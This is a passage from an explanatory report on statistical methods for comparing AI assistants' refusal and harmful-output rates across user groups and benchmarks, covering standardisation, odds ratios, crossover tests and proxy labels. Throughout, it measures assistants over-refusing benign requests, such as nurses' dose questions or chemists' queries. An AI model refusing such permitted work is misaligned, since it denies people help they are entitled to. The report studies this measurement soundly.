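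When an auditor compares user groups within one assistant, whether to adjust for request type depends on what the auditor wants to know. Suppose that half of nurses' requests concern drug doses, compared with 5% of everyone else's, and that all the requests are benign. The assistant refuses 10% of requests about doses and 1% of other requests, whoever asks. Its refusal rate is then 5.5% for nurses and 1.45% for everyone else. Adjusting for request type removes the whole gap, because the assistant refuses each type of request at the same rate for both groups. The unadjusted rates show that nurses get nearly four times as many refusals per request.

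Both results are correct. The adjusted one would matter to a nurse who suspects that the assistant treats her differently because of her job. A hospital deciding whether to buy the assistant needs the unadjusted one, because its nurses will keep asking about doses. The company can also use the unadjusted gap to see who would benefit from a more precise dose filter.

The Berkeley admissions study has the same structure. An applicant's sex influenced the choice of department, and the department influenced the chance of admission, so department was a mediator. The usual rule is not to hold a mediator fixed, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Bickel and colleagues could reasonably do so because a charge of discrimination usually concerns one path from cause to effect, not the total effect. The entry compares this with a black job applicant who lacks a qualification because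 of earlier discrimination. To judge the employer, we ask whether the applicant would have got the job if she had been white with the same qualifications. Statisticians call the effect of race in this comparison the *natural direct effect*. Finding no such effect can clear the employer without showing that the applicant had a fair chance in life.

Al Hasan and Biswas used an adjustment of the first kind in their audit of open models, giving every group in their benchmark the same mix of toxic and benign prompts. How well this works depends on how accurately the prompts are labeled. If a classifier wrongly marks harmless prompts about one group as toxic, and a model refuses them for the same mistaken reason, the adjustment will hide unfair refusals.

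### Unequal results from the best possible model

Even when an auditor has chosen sensible groups, a difference between them need not mean that the model is at fault. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person's income exceeds a certain level. They considered the best possible model, which gives the true probability of the outcome for the information it has. Even that model was not guaranteed to perform equally across groups in any of the situations they analysed, because some groups contain more cases that are hard to predict.

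Pfohl and colleagues studied predictors, not refusals, but a safety filter is also a predictor because it estimates whether a request is harmful. Suppose that some requests are plainly safe and others are ambiguous, that 5% of the ambiguous ones are harmful whoever sends them, and that the filter blocks every ambiguous request. If 20% of chemists' requests are ambiguous, the filter blocks 190 benign requests in every 1,000 they send. The over-refusal rate for chemists is therefore 190 out of 990 benign requests, or 19%. For general users, with 1% ambiguous requests, it is just under 1%. The filter applies the same rule to everyone, and no filter given only the request could better separate the harmful ambiguous requests from the benign ones.

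If ambiguous requests from chemists are less often harmful than the same requests from other people, knowing who is asking would help predict whether a request is harmful, and a filter without that information would block chemists more than necessary. In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, adding group membership to the model generally improved predictions in situations like this. Verification programmes for scientists are based on the same reasoning.

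Pfohl and colleagues suggest a controlled evaluation to find out how much of a performance gap comes from the cases themselves. The auditor reweights the whole population to have the same mix of cases as one group, then compares the model's performance on the reweighted population and on that group. If the performance is equal, the mix of cases explains the gap. In their test on American census data, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted income, but less of it when the model predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

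A serious weakness of this method is that a poor model can pass the test if it is equally poor for everybody with the same characteristics. For example, a crude filter that blocks every mention of a toxin treats the same request identically whether it comes from a chemist or a general user, so a controlled evaluation would attribute the whole gap in refusal rates to the chemists' questions. An auditor should therefore also check whether a better filter could distinguish the harmless questions from harmful ones.

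Biased samples are a separate problem. According to Pfohl and colleagues, if the chance of entering the sample depends only on group or on recorded characteristics, a model that knows each person's group and predicts as well as possible in the sample will also predict well in the population. This guarantee fails if the chance also depends on the outcome. In the example of posted conversations, the chance of being posted depended on both which assistant it was and whether it refused. Splitting those conversations by profession or language would not recover the true 5% unless the auditor knew how likely people were to post each kind.

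### Can a finer split always reverse the order again?

A company that comes out badly in a comparison by user group can object that a finer split might reverse the result once more. As a matter of arithmetic, this is often true. A refused 20% of specialists' requests and B refused 25%, but the specialists could divide like this:

| Specialists | A: refusals | B: refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 260 of 400 (65%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
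| Others | 540 of 3,600 (15%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |
| All specialists | 800 of 4,000 (20%) | 125 of 500 (25%) |

Assistant A now looks worse for both kinds of specialist. Pearl gives an example in which students who smoke get higher grades than nonsmokers overall, lower grades than nonsmokers of the same age, and higher grades than nonsmokers of the same age and family income. He also describes a diagram in which adding five factors one at a time can reverse the result at every step, and the correct answer alternates between the combined and the separate figures. Dividing users into more groups therefore does not always improve the comparison, and the auditor needs a reason to stop dividing them.

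The statistician R. A. Fisher, quoted by Lindley and Novick, accepted that subgroups with different rates "must always exist", but thought a probability statement about an individual was justified as long as we couldn't recognise which of those subgroups the individual belonged to. By this reasoning, an auditor who knows that virologists get far more refusals than other specialists should separate them, but doesn't have to separate people by traits that nobody can identify. This works for predicting one person's chance of a refusal, but it doesn't rule out confounding in the comparison between assistants, because an unrecognised trait can still influence which assistant people choose.

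The philosopher Nancy Cartwright proposed a much stricter rule in 1979, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. To test whether one thing causes another, she would hold fixed all the other causes of the effect, except those that the first thing itself brings about. For refusals, these would include profession, topic, wording and much else, so few groups would contain users of both assistants. Under Pearl's criterion, the auditor needs to hold fixed only enough to block the back-door paths. If virologists are equally common among the specialists who use each assistant, the auditor does not need to separate them to rank the assistants, however many refusals virologists get.

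The back-door criterion also limits the regress of ever finer splits. Once an auditor has removed all confounding and found that A lowers the average refusal rate, A must lower the rate in at least one subgroup of any further split by a trait that the assistants don't affect. If a finer table shows A as worse in every subgroup, either the new split introduced a bias, as the safety course did, or the difference is due to chance. But nobody can prove from the logs that all confounding has been removed. Random assignment comes closest, because nothing else then influences which assistant a user gets.

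Without random assignment, the auditor can still calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a result. Kireyev did this for the effect of refusals on users. In six of the 13 precise combinations, only a hidden factor that more than tripled the odds of a refusal between otherwise similar prompts could have overturned the result. For specialists, A's lead over B is five percentage points. If either assistant refuses virologists 50 points more often than other specialists, virologists' share of specialist requests would have to be more than ten points higher at B than at A to cancel that lead. In the table above, it is 30 points higher. The auditor can therefore ask a company that makes the objection to name the trait and show that its rival serves that many more people who have it.

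## How can results for several groups be combined into one comparison?

An employer choosing between assistants A and B for a mixed workforce usually wants a single refusal rate for each. *Direct standardisation*, the method behind the earlier estimate of what would happen if everybody used A or everybody used B, provides this. It averages each assistant's group rates, using each group's share of a chosen reference population as the weights. With all the requests to A and B together as the reference, general users get a weight of 77.5% and specialists 22.5%:

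A: 0.775 × 2% + 0.225 × 20% = 6.05%

B: 0.775 × 3% + 0.225 × 25% = 7.95%

The results are *standardised rates*. A's pooled rate was more than twice B's, but its standardised rate is about a quarter lower.

Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace the method to Neison, an English actuary. In 1844 he objected to comparing the health of districts by their average age at death, because no two districts had the same mix of ages.

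Other reference populations give different rates. In the table, the shares for the public and the hospital are invented. The last column gives B's rate minus A's, with a 95% margin of error calculated as if requests were independent.

| Reference population | Specialists' share | A | B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 1% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 1.0 ± 0.5 |
| B's users | 5% | 2.9% | 4.1% | 1.2 ± 0.5 |
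| Users of A and B combined | 22.5% | 6.05% | 7.95% | 1.9 ± 1.0 |
| A's users | 40% | 9.2% | 11.8% | 2.6 ± 1.6 |
| Equal weights | 50% | 11% | 14% | 3.0 ± 2.0 |
| A hospital's staff | 80% | 16.4% | 20.6% | 4.2 ± 3.2 |

A has the lower refusal rate in both groups, so it has the lower combined rate with every mix. The combined gap is a weighted average of the one-point gap for general users and the five-point gap for specialists, so it is always between one and five points. The margin of error grows with the specialists' share because B received only 500 requests from them. Even with the combined mix, those 500 requests account for about three-quarters of the uncertainty.

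### When a company publishes only totals

Direct standardisation requires the number of refusals in each group. If a company publishes only its user mix and its total number of refusals, an auditor can instead use *indirect standardisation*, which applies reference refusal rates for each group to the company's user mix and compares the resulting expected number of refusals with the actual number.

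The indirect method can show whether an assistant refuses more often than the reference rates would predict for its users, but it is unsafe for ranking two assistants. Suppose the reference rates are 2% for general users and 20% for specialists, and two assistants each refuse 4% of requests from general users and 20% from specialists. If 900 of every 1,000 requests to the first assistant come from general users, it refuses 56 when the reference rates predict 38, a ratio of 1.47. If only 100 of every 1,000 requests to the second come from general users, it refuses 184 when the reference rates predict 182, a ratio of 1.01. The first looks much worse, although both refuse each group at the same rate, because each ratio depends on that assistant's own mix of users. In 1934 the statistician Udny Yule called the indirect method "hardly a method of standardisation at all", as quoted by Keiding and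 Clayton.

### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

Medical researchers often combine groups with an odds ratio instead. The odds of a refusal are the number of refusals divided by the number of answers. For general users, A's odds are 120 to 5,880 and B's are 285 to 9,215, so the odds ratio for A against B is 0.66. For specialists, it is 0.75. The unadjusted odds ratio, calculated from the pooled figures, is 2.37.

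Mantel and Haenszel published a way of combining the group ratios in 1959. For each group k, let rₖ and sₖ be the refusals by A and B, uₖ and vₖ their answers, and nₖ the total number of requests:

odds ratio = Σ(rₖvₖ / nₖ) ÷ Σ(sₖuₖ / nₖ)

For A and B, the calculation is:

(71.3 + 66.7) ÷ (108.1 + 88.9) = 0.70

The result is an average of 0.66 and 0.75, with 55% of the weight on general users. These weights approximately reflect how precisely the data measure each group's ratio, so they don't describe the mix of users in any population.

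A single combined odds ratio is useful only if the odds ratios are similar in every group. Mantel and Haenszel called that assumption "usually untenable" and denied relying on it, but Keiding and Clayton argue that the usefulness of the Mantel-Haenszel formula depends on it. The assumption is reasonable for A and B. It fails for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's harmful-output tests, where their ranking reverses between the two routes. Fable 5.1's odds ratio is about 1.5 through the API and 0.3 with the claude.ai prompt. With equal numbers of prompts on each route, the formula would give 1.14, which describes neither route well.

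Readers can also mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of rates. A refuses 20% of specialists' requests and the other assistant refuses 25%, so A refuses them 20% less often. The odds ratio is 0.75, which a reader could misread as 25% less often. For a public ranking, standardised rates are easier to understand, and they make clear whose mix of users they describe.

### Choosing the reference population

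In 1915, Karl Pearson and J. F. Tocher pointed out that different standard populations give different answers and that people would usually object to any one choice. They tried to avoid choosing by calculating from the data the weights that made the difference most significant, but some of the weights were negative, which they called "irrational".

The choice of reference population depends on whose refusals matter for the decision. An audit can use the combined users of both assistants to estimate what would happen if they all used one product. But the larger company's customers then dominate the result, and adding a third assistant to the audit changes the reference population. If each of the first two assistants refuses less often than the other for some groups, this could reverse their ranking even though neither has changed.

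A regulator concerned with the whole country might weight each group by its share of the general public. That choice gives very little weight to biologists, who may have the most trouble with refusals, and some weight to people who never use an assistant. An operator, a business that builds an assistant into its own service, should weight each group by its share of the operator's customers. A hospital, for example, has little reason to care how often an assistant refuses teenagers.

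Weighting groups equally isn't neutral, because the result depends on how the auditor draws the groups. Averaging the two routes equally gives harmful-output rates of 2.90% for Fable 5.1 and 2.56% for Opus 5, so Opus 5 does better. If the auditor split claude.ai users into phone and desktop users, and each model had the same rate in both groups, the equal-weighted averages would be 2.09% for Fable 5.1 and 2.19% for Opus 5, so Fable 5.1 would do better.

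The auditor has to decide whether refusing a biologist should count as much as refusing a student, because no calculation can settle it. The auditor should publish the reference population and the reasons for choosing it before seeing any results. Otherwise a company could try several populations and report the one that ranks its product first. Publishing the group rates also lets readers who disagree with the weights substitute their own.

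### Weights from real requests

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose weighting test results by how common each kind of harmful request is in real use. Their groups are types of request instead of types of user, but the principle is the same:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

The refusal rates come from the benchmark AIR 2024, and the shares come from the WildChat conversations. The worked example uses Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024.

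| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Expected requests not refused, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

This table corrects a mistake in the paper's main text, which lists about 11,500 per million for violence and 1,200 for sexual content. The formula would give about 1,500 and 9,000 with the refusal rates printed beside those figures. The full results in the appendix show that the main text swaps both the refusal rates and the results for these two categories.

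With the correction, Claude 3 Haiku would answer about 1,000 times as many sexual requests as self-harm requests, although its refusal rates for the two differ by only 17 percentage points. The formula doesn't account for severity, and one harmful answer about suicide can matter more than many sexual stories. It also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, and it counts every reply that isn't a refusal, whether or not it is harmful.

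Yu and colleagues write that this reweighting "preserves model rankings". That is true within one type of request but not across types, as results for two other old models in their appendix show. Claude 3 Opus refused more often than Llama 3 8B on self-harm, hate and violence, but less often on sexual content (68.8% against 80.2%). With equal weights for the four types, Claude 3 Opus failed to refuse 14.9% of requests and Llama 3 8B 17.1%. Sexual content makes up 86% of requests of these four types in WildChat. Weighting by the WildChat shares reverses the ranking, with failure rates of 28.9% for Claude 3 Opus and 19.8% for Llama 3 8B.

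A standardised rate also differs from a total, which depends on how many people each assistant reaches. Yu and colleagues also estimate the potential harm from poor replies to American teenagers about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave replies below the paper's "good" standard 12.5% of the time, but the estimated monthly total was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the calculation assumes ChatGPT reaches about 20 times as many of these teenagers as Claude. A public health agency may need that total to decide which company to approach first, but it isn't relevant to a parent choosing an assistant.

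### When each assistant leads in some groups

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), a successor to the benchmark that Yu and colleagues used, shows the ranking of two models reversing between languages. It sent 14 models 670 harmful prompts in each of four languages: English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. A refusal scored 1, a partial or evasive reply 0.5 and full compliance 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher than GPT-4o in English (0.65 against 0.56) but lower over all four languages (0.53 against 0.57). This implies that Gemini averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages and GPT-4o about 0.57.

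English counts for 25% of the overall score, and GPT-4o leads at that weight. Gemini 2.5 Flash would lead if more than about 48% of harmful requests were in English and the rest were split evenly between the other three languages. The published scores are rounded to two decimals, which alone could put this threshold anywhere from 42% to 54%.

An auditor can publish such a threshold instead of a winner. An operator who expects between 60% and 90% of harmful requests to be in English then knows that Gemini did better on this test, without settling on an exact share. With more than two groups there is no single threshold, but the gap between the assistants still changes in a straight line as weight moves from one group to another. So an operator who can set a minimum and maximum for each group's share needs to check only the most extreme mixes those limits allow. An assistant that leads in all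 of them also leads in every other mix within the limits.

#### Testing whether a crossover is real

Small samples can produce an apparent crossover by chance. The usual test for this comes from Gail and Simon (1985). For each group, the auditor divides the difference between the two assistants' refusal rates by its standard error and squares the result. The auditor then adds up the squares separately for the groups where the first assistant refuses more often and the groups where the second does, and takes the smaller sum. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (2020) explains this statistic as the distance between the observed results and the nearest set of results without a crossover.

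*Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters* (Miller, Molinari and Stoye, 2024) gives a simpler form of the test for two separate groups. A crossover is significant at the 5% level if the two differences have opposite signs and each is more than 1.64 standard errors from zero.

The language crossover passes this test. Two models' scores on a prompt can differ by at most 1, so if the 670 prompts are independent, the standard error of an average difference can't exceed 0.039. The differences of 0.09 in English and 0.08 in the other languages are both more than twice that. But the same language model graded every reply, and the test can't detect whether it was less reliable in some languages than in others.

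A negative result is much weaker evidence. If two assistants are nearly equal in both groups, the test declares a crossover only about 0.5% of the time, not 5%, and Miller and colleagues note that it has little power to detect small crossovers. The threshold that the smaller sum must exceed also rises with the number of groups, from 2.7 for two groups to 6.5 for five. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reports a p-value of 0.0877 for the trial data that Gail and Simon used as their example, so even those data could not demonstrate a crossover at the 5% level.

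*Analysis and Interpretation of Treatment Effects in Subgroups of Patients* advises readers to disbelieve most apparent crossovers in clinical trials, because later trials have usually failed to replicate them. That advice probably applies less well to AI assistants. A drug that helps men seldom harms women, but companies deliberately set different rules for different topics and users. Crossovers between topics were also common in the benchmark comparisons described earlier.

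#### The worst-served group

An auditor can avoid choosing weights by comparing each assistant's highest group rate. B's is 25% and A's is 20%, so A does better. Fable 5.1's highest harmful-output rate is 5.33% and Opus 5's is 3.66%, both through the API, so Opus 5 does better. Pfohl and colleagues note that some researchers define fairness this way and train models to do as well as possible for their worst-served group.

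Comparing assistants by their worst group's refusal rate also involves a value judgement, because it gives all the weight to one group. Suppose one assistant refuses 21% of requests from a small group and 1% from everybody else, while another refuses 20% from everybody. The second assistant ranks higher under this rule, although it is far worse for nearly all users. The worst group's rate is therefore more useful alongside a standardised rate than in place of one.

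#### A small portfolio instead of one ranking

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) propose giving up the single ranking. They studied about 89,000 votes on 52 models in 116 languages from Arena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena. A ranking fitted to all the votes gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance in only about one vote in ten. Voters using different languages often disagreed. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

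They then fitted 388 more rankings to subsets of the votes, divided by language, language family and task. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the actual winner at least a chosen probability of winning. They built a portfolio of rankings by repeatedly adding the one that covered the most votes not yet covered. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, while the overall ranking covered 21% at the same threshold. They also built a portfolio of six models, which covered twice as many votes as the top six in the overall ranking.

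The 96% figure exaggerates how useful the portfolio would be. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicts it, and the rankings were fitted and scored on the same votes. A ranking and its exact reverse would together cover every vote between models with sufficiently different scores, but a user wouldn't know which of the two to follow.

Still, a portfolio works well for refusals if each recommendation is labeled with the users it is for. The portfolio for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 would list Opus 5 for developers using the API and Fable 5.1 for people on claude.ai, at least on harmful output. The portfolio for A and B would contain only A.

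### Many traits at once

Standardising for one trait can give the wrong answer if another trait also affects the outcome. Keiding and Clayton retell an example from the Danish economist Westergaard (1882). Between 1815 and 1870, 341 doctors in his data died. National death rates for men of the same ages would have led to 301 deaths, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But most of the doctors lived in Copenhagen or provincial towns, where death rates were higher. Using separate rates for Copenhagen, the towns and the countryside, Westergaard calculated 392 expected deaths, so the doctors were relatively healthy.

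An auditor could divide users by age, language, occupation and route in the same way. Five age bands, seven languages, four occupations and two routes already make 280 groups, many of which would contain few or no requests.

*Inverse probability weighting* avoids calculating a rate for each group. It gives more weight to requests that were unlikely to reach the assistant that received them. Of the 4,500 specialist requests in the example, 4,000 went to A and 500 to B, so each of A's counts 4,500 ÷ 4,000 = 1.125 times and each of B's counts nine times. With the corresponding weights for general users, A has the equivalent of 1,210 refusals in 20,000 requests (6.05%) and B has 1,590 (7.95%), the same rates as before.

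When there are many traits, a statistical model estimates the probability instead. If it predicts that a young German-speaking nurse has a 20% chance of using A, her requests to A count five times. The result depends on the model's accuracy, and a few requests with very large weights can dominate it.

The method also works only if similar people use both assistants. If the assistant people use can nearly be predicted from their traits, few requests are comparable, and weighting can't create more. Pfohl and colleagues mention an alternative that compares two populations only where they overlap. An auditor who does this should say who remains in the comparison, because the result no longer describes all of either assistant's users.

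### Groups missing from one assistant

Suppose B had no specialist users. Its refusal rate for them would be unknown and could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. With the combined mix, B's standardised rate would then be between 2.3% and 24.8%, compared with 6.05% for A. B's rate would be lower than A's only if B refused fewer than about 16.6% of specialists' requests. The auditor can publish this range, or narrow it by sending both assistants the same specialist prompts.

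An auditor can also legitimately leave out specialists and compare only general users, provided they change the title of the comparison to match. Otherwise readers may take B's 3% as a rate for everyone. But if B has no specialist users because its maker turns them away, a hospital could reasonably count that as a 100% refusal rate for specialists.

Ranking software can fill gaps in the data without a warning. Moondra and colleagues found an example among Arena's votes on creative writing in Italian. Voters had preferred a Llama 4 model to a GPT-4.1 model, and OpenAI's o3 to a model called Nova, but no voter had compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. The software still ranked all four, with the Llama model first and o3 second.

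## What if the auditor does not know who the users are, or has too few of them?

An auditor can only compare assistants by user group after assigning each request to a group. Companies don't record every trait that matters, and some groups send too few requests to give a reliable refusal rate.

### What companies know about their users

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its own customers, shows what a company usually knows about its users. The researchers had each user's country of registration, subscription plan and self-reported age, in bands of five to seven years. A company can also identify the language from the messages. These records are imperfect because people can give a false age or use ChatGPT without logging in.

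None of this reveals a user's race, religion or disability. Companies know the profession of people who apply to a verification programme, but rarely anybody else's.

An auditor can fill in missing user information by linking two datasets. Chatterji and colleagues obtained job and education categories for some users from publicly available data. Harvard D3, a research institute, explains that an outside vendor held the data and the researchers could run only pre-approved queries that returned totals. An auditor could get refusal rates by occupation in the same way. The rates would cover only people who appear in both datasets, and those with public job histories are probably not typical users.

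An auditor can also ask users who they are. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories and state their age, gender and country. The researchers studied only the users' messages, but an outside auditor could count refusals in such histories without the company's help. Volunteers are seldom representative, though. Of 212 Indian donors who also shared their search histories, 174 were men and only 18 were 45 or older.

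### OpenAI's experiment with names

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) made up for missing data on users' identities by assigning them names. The researchers took the opening messages of real conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a different first name, such as Ashley or Anthony. For gender, they used 30 of the most common names in American birth records. For race, they used 320 names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White people. The messages covered 66 common tasks, and GPT-4o compared the replies.

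Eloundou and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the quality of GPT-4o mini's replies by gender or race. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of replies to random messages, although the rate exceeded 2% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked to write a story. They also assessed refusal rates, but their main findings concern quality and stereotypes.

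Like the persona experiments, this method can't detect differences caused by what groups ask or how they write, as the paper acknowledges. Names could also affect only some conversations, because at the time ChatGPT knew the user's name in only about 15% of chats.

Writing style is not a neutral substitute for a stated identity either, because an auditor who sorted users by dialect would partly be measuring the effect of the dialect itself. In the experiment by Haq and Saldías, saying "I'm Black" made refusals more common, while writing in African American English made them rare.

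### Guessing who the user is

An auditor can also leave the requests as they are and guess who sent them. Guessing from names works well for gender but not for much else. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT models were given only the names on 263 profiles from the social network X. They got the gender right 94% of the time, race or ethnicity 69% and age group 35%. They got all three right for 23% of the profiles.

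Chatterji and colleagues used first names to estimate the gender of ChatGPT's users. Quartz reports that they excluded names that were ambiguous or missing from their reference lists. An audit that did this would leave out users with unusual names, whose refusal rates may well differ from those of other users.

An auditor can instead use a language model to infer who the users are from their whole conversations. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which donors described themselves, then had Llama-3.3-70B infer their age, gender and country from the rest. It did much better than chance overall, but its mistakes followed stereotypes that link technical topics with men and fluent English with Americans. It classified half of the women as men, assigned about half of the Pakistani users to other countries, and correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. An audit based on these guesses could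 not give a meaningful refusal rate for older users.

Newer models may do better, but *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six frontier models confidently misjudged authors' ages. It is a small case study of three texts, chosen because their style didn't match the author's age.

### What wrong labels do to refusal rates

When labels are wrong, the rate for each label is a mixture of several groups' rates:

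measured rate for label j = Σ (share of people labeled j who belong to group k) × (true rate of group k)

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, studied a method that guesses race from a person's first name, surname and address. American regulators have used such methods because lenders are generally not allowed to collect applicants' race except for mortgages. They compared the guesses with the race that 1.85 million voters in North Carolina had reported. Of the voters whom the method labeled Black, 74% had reported being Black. But the method labeled only 65% of all Black voters as Black, and 32% as White.

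Suppose an assistant refuses 10% of Black users' requests and 4% of everyone else's. If the labeling mistakes were unrelated to refusals, the measured rates with these labels would be 8.4% for users labeled Black and 4.6% for users labeled White, and the gap would shrink from 6 points to 3.8.

In practice, mistakes in guessing a person's group may be related to the outcome being measured. Xin and colleagues also found that car insurance cost $2.66 a month more for Black voters than for White voters when grouped by reported race. Mistakes unrelated to price would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the gap by guessed race was $3.42. The mistakes were related to price because the method uses addresses to guess race, and addresses also affect insurance prices.

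Mistakes of this kind can produce a measured gap where none exists. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women each send one request, and half of each group ask something technical. An assistant refuses 10% of technical requests and 2% of the others, so its refusal rate is 6% for both groups. If a model that guesses gender labels every man correctly but labels every woman who asks a technical question as a man, the measured rate is 7.3% for users labeled as men and 2% for users labeled as women.

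Wrong labels can also change the ranking of two assistants. In the example of A and B, suppose that a proxy recognises 80% of specialists and labels the rest as general users:

| Label | A: refusals | B: refusals |
|---|---|---|
| General users | 280 of 6,800 (4.1%) | 310 of 9,600 (3.2%) |
| Specialists | 640 of 3,200 (20%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

Assistant A refuses general users less often than B does (2% against 3%), but it looks worse here because the proxy counts 800 specialists among A's general users and only 100 among B's. The order changes once the proxy misses more than about one specialist in ten. A fairly accurate proxy can therefore still leave in much of the distortion that separate reporting is supposed to remove.

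Many proxies give a probability for each group, and an auditor can use these probabilities instead of assigning each user to the most likely group. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tested this on census data about high incomes, treating race as unknown. For the comparison the data could measure best, the probabilities gave a disparity of 0.034 ± 0.017, close to the 0.028 calculated from recorded race. Other comparisons were harder to estimate. Xin and colleagues also cite work by Kallus and others showing that proxies can generally establish only a range of possible values for a disparity. An auditor can narrow the range by asking a sample of users which group they belong to and checking the proxy against their answers.

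### Privacy and European law

Even correct guesses create privacy risks. In Zaman and Garimella's study, the first 5% of a person's history already contained most of the clues to gender and country, and removing explicit statements did not hide them. A company that inferred religion for an audit could later use it for advertising. *DAIQ* (2025) warns that inferred traits can become profiles that users can't inspect, correct or opt out of.

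European law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. These include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation, according to the page on the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*. Disability normally counts as health data. Age, gender, language and profession are not on the list, but ordinary data protection rules still apply to them.

The European Union's AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems a specific legal basis for using sensitive data to test for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended that legal basis to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, which would include general assistants. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

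The processing must be strictly necessary to detect or correct biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The company must also meet these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company pseudonymises and secures the data, and limits and documents access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
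- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The regulation permits these tests but does not require them for assistants outside the high-risk category. The word "strictly" was contested. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies asked for strict necessity in January 2026, and Mondaq reports that the negotiators' agreement reinstated it. A separate proposal to amend the EU's general data protection law was still going through the legislature in July, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

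These conditions make a public comparison difficult. A company would have to explain why a test with invented names wasn't enough, and it could answer that real groups ask for different things. An outside auditor apparently couldn't receive the sensitive records, so the company would have to calculate each group's refusal rate itself and publish only totals. It is also unclear whether ranking two products counts as detecting bias. Grouping users by language, country or access tier avoids most of these problems, so an auditor can start with those groups.

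### How many requests are enough?

Even with correct labels, a small group may send too few requests to tell two assistants apart. If their refusal rates are p and q, the standard approximation is:

requests per assistant = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The last row uses the overall over-refusal rates of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's claude.ai tests.

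| Rates to tell apart | Requests per assistant in the group | Total requests per assistant if the group sends 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 1,100 | 110,000 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 | 380,000 |
| 0.34% and 0.47% | 37,000 | 3.7 million |

These totals are small for a large company. Chatterji and colleagues report that ChatGPT received about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, or 380,000 every 12 or 13 seconds. The shortage is more serious for small companies and outside auditors, and for any trait that only a survey can reveal.

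The formula treats requests as independent, but one person's requests tend to resemble each other. If each user sends m requests and the correlation between them is ρ, the sample is worth only as much as this many independent requests:

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Zaman and Garimella's donors sent about 1,200 messages each on average. A group making up 1% of the donors would be about 11 people with 13,000 messages. If messages from the same person had a correlation of 0.05, those 13,000 would carry only about as much information as 200 independent ones. Recruiting more people would help far more than collecting longer histories.

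### Making the most of small groups

*Oversampling* means deliberately grading more requests from small groups. If an auditor grades 10,000 requests at random, a group that sends 1% of them contributes about 100. If the group's refusal rate is 2%, its margin of error is ±2.7 percentage points. Grading 5,000 requests from the group and 5,000 from everyone else reduces that margin to ±0.4. The auditor must weight the results to match the true user mix, and the margin for the pooled rate grows from about ±0.27 to ±0.38. The auditor also has to know who is in the group before grading, so oversampling works for access tier but not for religion.

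A *multilevel model* uses information from other groups to steady the estimate for a small one. In a simple version, each estimate is a compromise between the group's own rate and the average of all groups:

estimate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + sampling variance)

Suppose an assistant refuses 8 of 100 requests from one group, the average rate is 3%, and the true group rates have a standard deviation of two percentage points. The group's own rate gets a weight of about 0.58, so the estimate is 5.9% instead of 8%. If the group had sent 1,000 requests and been refused at the same rate, the weight would be 0.93 and the estimate 7.7%.

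This reduces false alarms, but it can hide a real problem. If the assistant truly refuses 8% of the group's requests, the model makes that rate look lower, and the smallest groups get the largest adjustment. The auditor should therefore publish the raw counts as well. Haq and Saldías used a multilevel model for another purpose, to account for some prompts being harder than others.

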